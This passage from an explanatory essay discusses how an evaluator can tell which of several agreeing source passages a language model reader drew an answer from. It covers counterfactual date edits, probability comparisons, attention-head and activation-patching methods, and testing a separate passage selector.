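If the reader answers "1976" after the change to A, A influenced that answer. An answer of "1974" is much harder to interpret, because the reader could have taken it from B, from the subtraction or from training, or could have compared all the sources. The evaluator should therefore also try the other edits in the table.

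The conflict may change how the reader works. The original passages all agree, so a reader could take the year from A without comparing it to anything. Once A gives 1976, both B and the subtraction contradict it, and the same reader might go with the majority and answer "1974". The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the reader never used A. Conversely, a reader that took the year from B might treat A's different date as a correction and switch to it, leading the evaluator to wrongly conclude that it had used A originally. Like the sufficiency test, the edit shows what the reader does with a new input, which may not be what it did with the original.

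Abbas and colleagues found that a model can detect such edits even when all the passages agree on the false number. Qwen2.5-14B gave both numbers and questioned the source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. The five other models did so in at most 0.9% of cases. When Qwen2.5-14B answered that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, it added that the dates seemed unusually high. More capable models would probably detect the edits more often, though the study didn't test any with more than 14 billion parameters.

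Small edits make the model less likely to question the source. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 43 cases when the dates moved by two to five years, compared with 193 when they moved by more than a century. Changing 1974 to 1976 is similarly small, but B still openly contradicts the new date, a conflict that never occurred in Abbas and colleagues' experiment.

The evaluator can also compare the probabilities of "1974" and "1976". If changing A raises the probability of "1976" from almost 0 to 0.30, A had some influence, even if the reader still answers "1974".

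Another approach is to give every source a different year: 1976 in A, 1977 in B, and a closing date of 2003 in C, which makes the subtraction give 1978. Training would still give 1974, so each possible source has its own answer and no year has a majority. But the conflict is even more obvious, so the reader is more likely to behave differently than it normally would.

### Looking inside the model

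Researchers can also trace which passage a model read by examining its attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. This needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely provide for their best models.

*In-Context Algebra* (2025) describes an attention head in a model that completes equations using facts in its input. If the input contains the exact fact needed, such as "kc = f", the head attends to it and promotes its answer, even when the equivalent fact "ck = f" is also present. If the exact fact is missing, the head attends to the equivalent one instead. A deletion test would show that neither fact is necessary, but not that the head uses the exact one when both are present.

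Attention alone doesn't prove that the answer depends on what a head attends to. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a more direct test on heads that copy names. The test replaces the information that these heads read at a name's first mention with information from a prompt that has a different name there. If the heads then promote the new name, they were carrying information from that position, because the replacement would have no effect if they were only promoting whichever name repeats.

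The same method could work for the plant. An evaluator would run the reader on the original passages but replace what its heads read at the year in A with what they would have read if A gave 1976. If this made "1976" more probable, the reader was using A. The text would contain no contradiction, although the reader's internal states would.

Most language models let each word draw on all earlier words, which complicates this check. If A comes before B, the model's internal representation of B may already include information from A, so a head that attends to B could be using information from both. The reader may also use several heads that attend to different copies. In that case, it used both passages, and the evaluator shouldn't expect to find a single source.

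Other recent work identifies the attention heads that find evidence, but not which copy of the evidence they use. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) ranks the heads of a small image-and-text model by how strongly they attend to the part of an image that contains the evidence. Disabling the top four hurt performance far more than disabling four random heads in the same layers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, look for the attention heads that connect an answer to its source. They remove each sentence in turn to find the one whose removal changes the model's predictions most, then find the heads whose output changes most without that sentence. Their top-ranked sentence matched the annotated evidence about 10.7 percentage points more often than other methods' did. But the search starts with leave-one-out, so if the context repeats a fact, the search could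 start from the wrong sentence.

None of these studies tried to determine which of two copies a document reader used. The tools for such a test exist, but its reliability on long documents is unknown.

### When the reader sees only the selection

If a pipeline gives the reader only the selected text, the reader can't have used copies of the evidence outside the selection. The evaluator still needs the empty-context run to check whether the reader answered from its training. If the selection contains both A and B, the evaluator also needs an edit or an internal test to find out which one the reader used.

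This doesn't show how the selector chose. The selector read all five passages, so passages that never reached the reader may still have affected the answer. For example, the selector might pick A only because B confirms it, in which case B helped determine the answer even though the reader never saw it. The selection is faithful to the reader but doesn't fully account for the whole system.

The selector may also have worked out the answer first, or known it from training, and then looked for a passage that matched. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined a related choice in Llama 3.1 8B, which both answered questions and decided whether to cite a document. They swapped internal activations between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one to see which activations changed the decision to cite.

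The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing and answering may run in parallel, but they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document.

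A separate selector could rely on similar shortcuts, and the reader's behaviour wouldn't reveal it. An evaluator has to test the selector itself by changing the other passages and checking what it picks. If it still picks A after the evaluator removes B, it didn't need B's confirmation. If it drops A when the evaluator changes B to 1976, B was affecting its choice.
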